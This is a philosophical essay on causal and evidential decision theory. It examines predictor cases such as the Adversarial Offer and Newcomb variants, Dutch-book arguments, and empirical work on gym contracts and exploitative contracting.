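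The cases differ in the reasons for the second-best option. You send the email to spare your mother's feelings, which is also a reason to call and be kind. Pierre's reason for telling tonight is the laugh, which counts against keeping the secret. A better friend would have to give up the laugh, so Pierre shouldn't use his disloyalty as an opportunity to get it. White therefore proposes what he calls an anti-opportunism constraint. When an expected failing makes someone consider a second-best option, the reasons that favour it over the best option don't count towards justifying it, and the remaining reasons must be enough by themselves.

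The buyer's payment passes this test if buying a box on Tuesday is a failing. She does best by turning down both offers, second best by paying on Monday, and worst by turning down Monday's offer and then buying a box on Tuesday. She pays to avoid a larger loss, and wanting to avoid losses is also a reason to turn down both offers.

One could object that she is evading the matter by predicting that she will buy a box when she should decide not to. White discusses a similar objection from Berislav Marušić, who argues that someone who predicts an act that is up to her treats it as if it were not. White answers that a person who expects to abandon a resolution can't settle the matter by making one now. She can still accept that the later choice will be hers and that she will be responsible for it.

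White also discusses Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably relapse and would then save about $10. Keeping the pack passes his test, since saving money doesn't conflict with quitting for good. It still seems wrong to him, because throwing the pack away would help her quit. He is unsure whether this calls for a second rule or whether the better chance of quitting already outweighs the $10. Similarly, the buyer should look for ways to make a purchase less likely before she pays to escape it. Leaving her purse at home on Tuesday would be cheaper than paying 20 cents, but the example doesn't allow it.

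Schwarz can use this defence more easily than a follower of orthodox CDT can. The follower would be paying on Monday to prevent herself from buying a box on Tuesday, even though buying one is the correct choice under her own theory.

### Paying to swap any box

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow describes a case in which the payment can't be a precaution because it is the last thing the chooser does. She takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, for free. Before seeing what is in it, she may pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). She knows all this from the start. A predictor has forecast which box she will end up with and left nothing in it, $100 in the next box, and a bill for $100 in the remaining one.

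| | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: she ends with A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| Forecast: she ends with B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| Forecast: she ends with C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

If the predictor is never wrong and she has taken A, only the first two forecasts are possible, because she can end up only with A or B.

| | Forecast: ends with A | Forecast: ends with B |
|---|---|---|
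| Keep A | $0 | −$100 |
| Pay $60 and take B | $40 | −$60 |

Switching is $40 better in both columns, so CDT recommends it whatever she believes about the forecast or herself. The predictor will have foreseen this, so B is empty and she loses $60. If she had kept A, the predictor would have foreseen that too, and she would have lost nothing. The same reasoning applies if she starts with B or C.

Gallow's own version uses a predictor who is right 80% of the time and wrong in each of the other two ways 10% of the time. With a for her credence that she will keep A, the values are

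Keep A: $70a − $70

Pay $60 and take B: $70a − $60

She now gains only $10 by switching, but CDT still recommends it. On average, the box she ends with is worth nothing (0.8 × $0 + 0.1 × $100 − 0.1 × $100), so she loses $60 a round.

Knowing all this in advance doesn't help the sophisticated chooser, because every first choice leads to the same $60 payment. At the party and in the Monday offer, by contrast, she could improve her result by acting on her forecast. Only a resolute chooser, who takes a box and keeps it, breaks even. Refusing to act on unstable evaluations doesn't help either, because switching in the second stage is ratifiable, and deliberational CDT and Gallow's own theory also recommend it.

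The payment also seems pointless, because she could have taken B in the first place. Whatever the forecast was, taking B and keeping it leaves her $60 better off than taking A and paying to exchange it for B.

Schwarz finds this case more troubling than the Monday offer for that reason. He argues that the outcome of the first stage is also unsettled. For example, if she knows she will switch, choosing A means ending up with B and paying $60.

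| First choice | Forecast: ends with B | Forecast: ends with C | Forecast: ends with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then switch to B | −$60 | −$160 | $40 |
| B, then switch to C | $40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| C, then switch to A | −$160 | $40 | −$60 |

None of the first choices is ratifiable. If she supposes that she will start with A, the predictor expected her to end with B, and she would do $100 better by starting with B and ending with C.

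Schwarz adds that being undecided is unstable too, but this seems to be based on a slip. His table for the first stage has −$160 where the one above has −$60, because he counts the contents of the box she hands back instead of the one she receives. His later table of complete plans has the right amounts. With the corrected amounts, someone equally inclined towards each of the three boxes values each of them at −$60. If the predictor foresees how her indecision will end, being undecided is also worth −$60. No box then looks better to her than remaining undecided, so being undecided is stable by Schwarz's own test. She still pays $60 in the second stage.

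The result changes if the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz noted in a discussion with Gallow that all three forecasts would then be equally likely, even after she had taken a box. On average, keeping the box would gain her nothing and switching would lose her $60, so she should keep it.

Gallow and Schwarz both defend the switch, but in different ways. Gallow compares the chooser at different times to separate people who can't coordinate. If everyone in a village grazes as many animals as he likes, the villagers ruin the common pasture, although nobody has chosen irrationally. Similarly, a series of rational choices may lead a person who can't bind her later self to a predictable loss. Schwarz replies that this kind of tragedy requires a conflict of interest. Villagers who all cared only about the village's total welfare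 would not ruin the pasture, and the chooser wants the same total in both stages.

His reply seems right, and he explains it by the case's resemblance to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts that two people will each take A first. One follows EDT, so the predictor expects her to keep A and leaves it empty. The other follows CDT, so the predictor expects her to switch and puts the $100 bill in A. By the second stage, the follower of CDT holds the box with the bill and can exchange it for an empty one, which is worth $60 to her.

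Gallow had rejected this kind of defence because both people start with the same three boxes containing the same amount of money. Schwarz concedes that the first-stage options are not strictly worse for the follower of CDT. The comparison with Newcomb's problem therefore explains why she switches once she holds A, but it doesn't show that she lost because she was offered worse options.

### Following an earlier plan

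A causal decision theorist could try to build resoluteness into the theory, as in a proposal that Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT. A person following policy-CDT evaluates whole plans and then sticks to the chosen plan at each later point, as if she had been able to commit herself to it. In the Monday offer she has four plans: pay, buy box 1, buy box 2, or turn everything down. Whatever the forecast was, turning everything down leaves her 20 cents better off than paying, so she never pays and avoids the certain loss.

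But she still loses money on average if she evaluates the plans on Monday. The seller made his forecast on Sunday, so none of the plans can affect it. The proof that some box is worth at least $0.50 more than its price therefore applies to plans as well. Policy-CDT recommends a plan to buy a box, so she loses an average of 25 cents instead of a certain 20 cents.

She does better if she evaluates the plans as of Saturday. A commitment made then would affect the forecast, so a plan to buy either box is worth −$0.25 and a plan to turn everything down is worth $0. A resolute buyer who followed Saturday's plan would keep all her money. So policy-CDT needs a rule about when to evaluate the plans, and Oesterheld and Conitzer show that one natural rule has odd consequences.

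Under the rule, an agent follows the plan she would have committed herself to just before the first decision in the problem. Suppose a woman decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The peppermint affects nothing else, but it makes Thursday the day of her first decision, so she must follow the plan she would have committed herself to before the scan. Committing to one box then would have caused the predictor to fill the opaque box, so she takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would have been on Saturday, after the scan, and she would have taken both boxes.

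Few causal decision theorists would accept that a peppermint can matter in this way. In McClennen's terms, policy-CDT violates separability, the principle that what a person should do now doesn't depend on which decisions she faced earlier or might have faced. A follower of policy-CDT could avoid the peppermint problem by always evaluating plans as of a time before the forecast. But then she would take one box in every such version of Newcomb's problem, which is the choice CDT was meant to reject.

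Another difficulty arises if someone else makes Monday's decision. Suppose the buyer shares a bank account with a spouse who has the same beliefs and follows the same theory, and the seller makes Monday's offer to the spouse. If both follow standard CDT, the spouse pays the $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer say it is unclear what policy-CDT should recommend, since neither spouse is carrying out their own plan.

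Control over a whole plan can also make a follower of CDT worse off. Schwarz adapts a case from Arif Ahmed in which a closed box holds $100 if a perfect predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box. A second box is empty, so taking it too doesn't change what she gets. She may toss a coin to decide whether to take one box or both. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. She then bets on whether the predictor correctly forecast the number of boxes she took. A bet that the forecast was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

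If she faces the two choices separately, Schwarz thinks she should take one box and then bet that the forecast was right, which earns her $125. But she can't rationally choose this as a single plan. If she is going to follow it, the closed box is full and the forecast was "one box", so she would get $175 by taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong. The only plan she can rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet that the forecast was wrong. This earns her $75 on average, because the closed box is then full only half the time. She would therefore do better not to bind her later choice, even if she could.

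### Gym members who overestimate their visits

Businesses also profit when people mispredict their own later choices. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs, using records that cover more than three years from April 1997.

The two more expensive clubs offered three kinds of contract. A monthly contract usually cost between $70 and $85 a month and renewed itself until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year unless the member signed up again. Visits were free under both. Customers could instead pay $12 for a single visit or $100 for a ten-visit pass.

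A flat fee of $75 a month is cheaper than the pass, at $10 a visit, for anyone who goes more than 7.5 times a month. But the 866 members who began with a monthly contract and received no large subsidy from an employer went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months. They paid an average of $75.26 a month, or $17.27 a visit. About 80% of them would have saved money by using the pass for the same number of visits. Among those who joined early in the period, the average member paid $1,423 over the whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with the pass.

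Their behaviour would make more sense if they had expected to go more often. DellaVigna and Malmendier had no record of the members' expectations, so they surveyed 48 people in a shopping mall in California. The health club users they asked expected to make 9.5 visits in the following month, while average attendance in the New England records was 4.17. At 9.5 visits, a fee of $75.26 would come to about $7.92 a visit, and the monthly contract would be a good choice.

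Members also seem to have been wrong about when they would cancel. On average, they paid $187 over the 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract. After a little over a year, members who had started with a monthly contract were 17% more likely to still be enrolled than those who had started with an annual one, even though the monthly members had paid extra to be able to leave at any time.

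The evidence counts against two other explanations for the high price per visit. One is that the clubs failed to record some visits. However, employees swiped members' cards while the members exercised, and the clubs had to report attendance accurately to the companies that subsidised some memberships. The other is that members wanted a benefit that the pass didn't include. The only such benefit was the right to rent an overnight locker. Only 9.4% of users rented one, and excluding those users didn't change the result.

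Members may instead have known they were lazy and chosen a flat fee to encourage themselves, since each extra visit would then be free. That would make them sophisticated choosers paying for a precaution. It could explain why they paid $17 a visit, but not why people expected to go more than twice as often as members did, or why members kept paying for months after they had stopped going. DellaVigna and Malmendier favor the explanation that members were overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, but allow that pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings.

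The evidence about expectations is the weakest part of the study. The people in the mall were not members of these clubs, and nobody checked how often they went afterwards. When the researchers asked all 48 to imagine going five times a month, 30 preferred the pass, but 18 still chose a $70 monthly contract that would have cost $20 more. Some people may simply like flat fees. The long delays before cancelling don't depend on the survey, though. An accurate forecaster with no reason to stay would rarely pay $187 to put off writing a letter.

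### Contracts designed around a false forecast

The clubs may have profited from their members' mistakes without planning to. *Behavioral Contract Theory*, a review of the economics of contracts, uses the term exploitative contracting for research on contracts designed mainly to take advantage of such mistakes. DellaVigna and Malmendier point to a growing literature on how profit-maximising firms respond to customers with unusual preferences or beliefs, including work by Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi. In *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, Eliaz and Spiegler (2006) model customers who differ only in how well they foresee changes in their own tastes. The firm knows that a customer's tastes will change. The customer believes there is a probability t that they will stay the same, so a higher t means a more naive customer.

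A simplified example shows how a firm can profit from this. A shopper opens a store card in spring, intending to pay off her balance in December. The shop knows that by then she will be willing to give up as much as $60 to put off paying. The contract gives her a bonus if she pays on time and adds a charge if she doesn't. Suppose in spring she cares only about these two amounts.

If she pays late, she loses the bonus as well as paying the charge, so in December she will pay late as long as the two add up to no more than $60. In spring she thinks that she will pay on time with probability t, so she accepts the contract if

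t × bonus ≥ (1 − t) × charge

The largest charge that meets both conditions is $60 × t, with a bonus of $60 × (1 − t).

| t, her probability that her tastes won't change | Bonus for paying on time | Charge for paying late | What she expects in spring | What the shop collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $6 | $54 | $0 | $54 |
| 0.5 | $30 | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| 0.1 | $54 | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| 0 | $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

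The contract is in effect a bet on what she will do in December. She thinks the bet is fair, but the shop knows it will win, and it collects more if she is more naive.

In the table, the shop knows how naive each customer is. If it didn't know and offered all these contracts to everyone, a shopper with t = 0.9 would choose a larger bonus than $6. For example, she would expect to make $24 from the contract with a $30 bonus. Eliaz and Spiegler work out the most profitable set of contracts for a firm that knows only how naivety is distributed among its customers. The firm offers relatively sophisticated customers a perfect commitment device, which holds them to their present plans, and offers more naive customers an exploitative contract. It makes more profit from customers who are more naive.

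Such losses can shrink in some markets. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting With Time-Inconsistent Agents*, study consumers who give extra weight to the present and don't foresee that they will keep doing so. They find that the resulting welfare loss shrinks towards zero as contracts cover longer periods, even if firms don't know how naive their customers are. The loss doesn't vanish if firms don't know how strongly customers favour the present, or if they can't offer exclusive contracts.

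### False forecasts and accurate ones

The shopper and the overconfident gym member lose money because their forecasts are wrong. If the member learned she would go four times a month, she could buy the pass instead, and if the shopper knew her tastes would change, she would turn down the contract with the $54 charge.

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can forecast her own choice accurately and correctly predict on Monday how much she will lose on average on Tuesday. Records of a thousand earlier buyers like her would then only confirm what she believes. She still buys a box on Tuesday because of how she uses her credences when she evaluates a purchase according to CDT.

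The buyer also prefers more money to less on both Monday and Tuesday. The shopper's preferences, by contrast, change between spring and December, when she would rather keep her money for longer. It is therefore debatable which preferences should determine whether the charge is a loss.

The businesses can also rely on forecasts of average behavior, while the seller has to predict which box a particular buyer will choose. A gym can set its fees knowing only how often members go on average, without knowing which of them will stop coming. The seller couldn't profit from knowing only that half of all buyers take box 1.

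## When a loss to a better-informed party shows irrationality

A buyer who loses money to the seller of the boxes can offer the excuse that he knew more than she did. Philosophers usually accept this excuse when they use a Dutch book to test whether someone's credences fit together. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) gives a case where the excuse doesn't apply. Alan is 60% confident that all whales are mammals and 50% confident that not all of them are. He therefore thinks it fair to pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if they all are, and 50p for a bet that returns £1 if not. If he buys both, he pays £1.10 and gets back £1, whether or not all whales are mammals. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about whales, and Alan could have worked out the result himself.

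A bookmaker with extra information can also make money from people whose credences are rational. Suppose a woman thinks at breakfast that a cricket match has an even chance of being cancelled, so she sells a bet that pays £1 if it is cancelled for 50p. Storm clouds then appear, her credence rises to three quarters, and at lunchtime she buys the same bet back for 75p. She has lost 25p, but she did nothing wrong by changing her mind. A bookmaker who knew at breakfast how her credences would change could always profit in this way. Philosophers therefore usually require that the bookmaker know no more than his customer.

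### Equal evidence and equal limits

In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) think this rule is too strict in one way and too lax in another. Suppose a woman is looking at a coin that shows heads, but her credence in heads is still one half. A bookmaker who looks at the coin knows more than she does, but only because she ignores what she can see. So the rule should require the two to have the same evidence, even if they draw different conclusions from it.

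The rule allows the bookmaker too much reasoning power. If a person can't solve a class of very hard computing problems, losing to a bookmaker who can solve them shows nothing about her rationality. The bookmaker should therefore share any of her limits that isn't itself a failure of rationality. Both changes to the rule are meant to ensure that she can know, from her own point of view, that the deals will lose her money.

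It is less clear whether a loss shows irrationality when the bookmaker knows more than the customer about the customer herself. In another of Mahtani's examples, Charlotte's credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but she is only 80% sure that this is her credence. She will accept 80p now in return for paying £1 if her credence is 0.75. A bookmaker who can see her credences knows that she will accept and that she will lose 20p. Mahtani thinks Charlotte may still be coherent, since coherence no more requires her to know her own credences than to know her blood group. The seller of the boxes has a similar advantage, because he knows a fact about the buyer that she doesn't.

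Mahtani proposes calling someone incoherent only if they would lose under every reinterpretation of the non-logical words in the bets. By this test, Alan is incoherent and Charlotte is not. The buyer's credences are also coherent, since they obey the laws of probability, so the complaint against her is about how she uses them.

### Not knowing one's own mind

The Reflection principle holds that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. Zollman and Dorst consider a woman who violates it. Her credence that a fair coin lands heads is 0.5. If it lands heads, she will learn this tomorrow and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and stay at 0.5. Her expected credence for tomorrow is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than her credence today.

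She can lose money because of this. Suppose she has to post a price at which she will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 on heads. Today the bookmaker buys one for 50 cents. If she posts $1 tomorrow, the coin landed heads, so he does nothing and collects $1 on his ticket. If she posts 50 cents again, it landed tails, so he sells her two worthless tickets for $1 in total. She loses 50 cents either way. He doesn't need to see the coin, since he can infer from her price how it landed.

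Zollman and Dorst describe two people who might fail to make the same inference. The first has unstable opinions. She always knows her own credences, but after the coin lands tails, she thinks it may have landed heads without her learning of it, a possibility she had ruled out the day before. The second doesn't know her own credences. After the coin lands tails, she is unsure how it landed, but she can't tell that she is unsure, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is certain it landed heads.

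| How the bookmaker works | Person with unstable opinions | Person who doesn't know her own credences |
|---|---|---|
| He responds to the prices she posts | Loses | Loses, unless she learns from her own prices |
| He offers bets and responds to her answers | Loses | Loses, unless she learns from her own answers |
| He fixes all his offers in advance | Loses | Safe |

Zollman and Dorst conclude that the person with unstable opinions is incoherent. The other person can notice when she is about to post 50 cents for the second time, infer that the coin landed tails, and post a price of zero instead. But then her violation of Reflection disappears as soon as she acts.

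This way out depends on her knowing that she acts reliably on her credences, which would make her behaviour a perfect test of what she believes. But suppose she decides whether to take each bet by calling a few possibilities to mind, so that chance affects her answer. She may then sometimes accept an even bet on something she is only 40% confident of. Accepting it doesn't show her how confident she is, so she can remain ignorant of her own credences. But a bookmaker can't guarantee himself a profit from her, because he can't be certain which bets she will take. Zollman and Dorst leave open what coherence requires of such a person.

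The buyer in the Adversarial Offer doesn't violate Reflection. When she is equally likely to buy either box, her credence that box 1 is full is 0.5. It will be 0.25 if she buys box 1 and 0.75 if she buys box 2, and these average 0.5. She also can't avoid the loss by noticing what she is about to do. The woman with the coin only has to correct her price once, but under CDT the buyer's corrections only move her from one box towards the other, never towards refusing.

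How reliably she follows orthodox CDT also affects what she can foresee. If she knows she always follows it, she can foresee that she will buy a box and probably lose money. If she might decline the offer out of caution or inattention, she can foresee only that buying would lose money on average.

### A seller who never looks inside

The original Adversarial Offer breaks the rule of equal evidence, since the seller has a forecast and the buyer doesn't. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version with an outside predictor and closed boxes, the seller has no such advantage. He still expects to make 25 cents on each sale, which he calculates from facts the buyer also knows.

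One may object that the loss still depends on somebody's extra knowledge. Suppose a bookmaker hasn't seen how a coin landed but sells bets that a friend prepared after looking, always on the side that lost. A customer who has never heard of the friend can't be blamed for losing, even though the bookmaker knows no more about the coin than she does. So losing to someone with no extra knowledge isn't enough to show that she is irrational.

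But if the customer has heard about the friend, she has no excuse for buying. The Adversarial Offer resembles this second version in that the buyer knows how the predictor fills the boxes. She doesn't know which box is empty, but she knows that whichever box she buys will probably be empty, which is all she needs to know to keep her dollar.

A follower of CDT can fairly insist that the two cases also differ. The bookmaker's offer of a bet on the coin is already bad news, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. With the boxes, she gets bad news only when she buys one, and CDT gives no weight to news that comes from the act itself. The outside predictor therefore answers the complaint that the seller knew more, but doesn't settle whether foreseeing a loss in this way is a reason to refuse.

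Oesterheld and Conitzer regard a certain loss as stronger evidence of irrationality than an average one because the two theories disagree about what an "expected" result is. The buyer may deny that −$0.25 is the right figure for comparing buying with refusing. She can't raise the same objection to the 20 cents she pays on Monday to cancel the offer, since turning down both deals would certainly have cost her nothing.

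### Riches reserved for the irrational

A more general defence is that such losses don't measure rationality, because the predictor has set up the situation to disadvantage followers of CDT. This is the two-boxers' standard defence in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers taunt them with "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

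Wells supports this answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a variant called Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the chooser has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and gets a million, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is much richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind each time, and Green could not have done better. Wells concludes that people's earnings are evidence about the quality of their choices only if they had equal opportunities.

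A one-boxer can reply that Blue knows the colour of his eyes, so his choice gives him no new evidence, and EDT also recommends that he take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence of what the box contains. But this difference matters only if such evidence is a reason for choosing, which two-boxers deny.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz traces the disagreement to what counts as facing the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which guests who have endorsed CDT get a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Because the guests have different options, the quality of their meals is no evidence of the quality of their theories. Arif Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose, and by that standard one-boxers do better. Schwarz compares people for whom all the relevant facts outside their control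 are the same, including the contents of the box, and by that standard two-boxers do better. Schwarz admits that neither of them can justify his standard without begging the question.

He had already used the defence for a sure loss that involves no predictor. In his game from *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a woman and her clone each have a closed box. Depending on a fair coin toss, both boxes hold $60 or both are empty. Each player keeps the money if she opens a full box, but pays $40 for every empty box that either of them opens. Opening is worth $10 more to her on average whatever the clone does, so CDT recommends it. Beforehand, each can also pay $65 for a bet that returns $140 if the boxes are empty. (Schwarz's text has the bet paying if they are full, but his figures require the opposite.) The bet is worth $5 more than it costs, so CDT recommends that too. If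 both follow CDT, each ends up with

Boxes full: $60 − $65 = −$5

Boxes empty: −$80 − $65 + $140 = −$5

Two followers of EDT would buy the bet, leave their boxes shut and gain $5 each on average. Schwarz replies that they do better because of their partners. A follower of CDT whose partner left her box shut would gain $15 on average. With a partner who opens hers, the best she can do is lose $5, and leaving her own box shut would cost her $15 on average.

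This is a good defence of the clones, since neither has a safe option. Even a player who refuses the bet and leaves her box shut pays $40 if her partner opens an empty box. But the buyer of the boxes can keep all her money by not buying, whatever anyone else has done. Schwarz later used a similar defence for Gallow's chooser, who pays to swap one box for another. He didn't use it for the Adversarial Offer, where he denies that CDT recommends buying.

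It wouldn't work there even by his own standard of comparison. Suppose that buyers take each box equally often, and that a wrong forecast about a buyer always names the other box. Consider only people who face an empty box 1 and a full box 2. Three quarters of the buyers among them take box 1 and lose $1, while the rest take box 2 and gain $2:

0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25

Anyone who refuses to buy is in this group only because the predictor mistook her for a buyer of box 1, and she loses nothing. The same holds for people who face a full box 1 and an empty box 2. So even when the contents are the same for everyone, buyers do worse on average than people who refuse. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers who face the same contents.

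Refusing to buy is never the best option, whatever the boxes contain, but that doesn't rule it out. A patient with two unlabelled bottles, one holding a cure and the other a poison, had better drink neither, although one of them would make her well. CDT can agree about the bottles. So its defender can't justify buying a box just by saying that the buyers' mistake was to take the wrong one, even though those who took box 2 did better than anyone who refused. She has to rely on the credences CDT tells her to use, and can no longer blame the loss on the situation.

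### A bad case for every theory

No theory of choice can guarantee that its followers will always do at least as well as everyone else. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct a case in which any given theory X can do badly. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The chooser knows this and may take only one box.

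If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent one gets $1,000. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque one gets $2,000. If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, and followers of a theory that requires taking the transparent one do at least as well as X's followers. The boxes are the same for everyone, because the organiser only has to work out what X recommends, not predict the chooser.

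Skalse suggests that followers of different theories may not face the same problem, because if they know which theory they follow, they have different credences about the boxes, given what they might do. On that view, much of the comparison between one-boxers and two-boxers would also fail. But the complaint about the Adversarial Offer depends only on comparing the money the buyer leaves with to the money she brought, so it doesn't need a comparison between people.

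Oesterheld and Conitzer distinguish voluntary losses from missed gains because problems built to reward a rival theory give no general way to make people volunteer for a loss. Suppose we change Skalse's case so that the opaque box costs $1 and refusing it is free. The box is empty if X permits buying it and holds $3 otherwise. If X recommends refusing, its followers miss a $2 profit but keep their money. They can lose a dollar only if X permits them to buy the empty box.

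### Where EDT disagrees with itself

EDT also has trouble when a person makes more than one choice. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT who hasn't yet seen the contents would pay to commit to taking one box, but once she has seen them, EDT recommends taking both. With a 90% accurate predictor, Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 not to look, the difference between $900,000 for taking one box unseen and $101,000 for taking both. Functional decision theory avoids this change of mind by recommending one box even to someone who can see the contents, a recommendation that Schwarz calls insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

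Followers of EDT who pay not to look still end up richer than followers of CDT, so two-boxers can't use this case to make the same taunt against one-boxers. Lewis thought no case on Newcomb's own terms would let them do so. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. If the chooser believes him, that choice is strong evidence of a million, which makes it rational by that standard. The announcement contradicts itself, so the predictor can reward irrationality by EDT's standard only if he takes her by surprise.

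Wells claims to have found another case that reverses the advantage. A fair coin toss decided whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The chooser can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A perfect predictor, who arrived after the toss, predicted her choice and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and he expected her to take it for free, and off if it holds the bill and he expected her to pay. Otherwise he tossed another coin to set it. She sees the light before she chooses, unless she pays $2,000 not to.

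| What she knows about the light | EDT value of paying for the box | EDT value of taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| It is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| It is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the light shows, EDT recommends that a follower who sees it pay $3,000 for a box she could have for nothing. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Wells thinks the two had an equal opportunity, because the first coin toss settled the contents before anyone made a forecast. According to *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, his example could describe any of four decision problems, and in each of them followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT.

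An evidentialist might say she loses because she can't bind herself to taking the box for free, which she would gladly do. Wells answers that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, yet they keep their money. The same answer counts against CDT in the Monday offer, where followers of EDT can't bind themselves either and pay nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give two reasons for thinking CDT's inconsistency is worse, one of which is that it leads to a Dutch book. That reason is weaker than it looks, because they also cite a Dutch book against followers of EDT, which Conitzer published in 2015 and based on a puzzle about a sleeper who can't remember whether she has woken before. The $2,000 payment in Wells's case is also as wasteful as the 20 cents on Monday. Whatever is in the box, the person paying would have been $2,000 better off by keeping the money and then taking the box for free.

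Their other reason is better. In the transparent-box case, EDT changes its recommendation once the chooser has seen what the boxes hold, because her choice is then no longer evidence about their contents. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, CDT changes its recommendation once the predictor has made the forecast, because the chooser can no longer affect it. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in the Adversarial Offer to explain why the buyer values a purchase differently on the two days.

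CDT can also lead the buyer to lose money on average through a single decision. EDT can't recommend a purchase that loses money on average, given her evidence, if she can refuse for free, because EDT calculates exactly that average. A causal decision theorist can object, as Schwarz does about Newcomb's problem, that judging theories by this average assumes EDT from the start. The objection is weaker if the predictor is never wrong, because the buyer then knows, without calculating any average, that she will lose her dollar if she buys a box.
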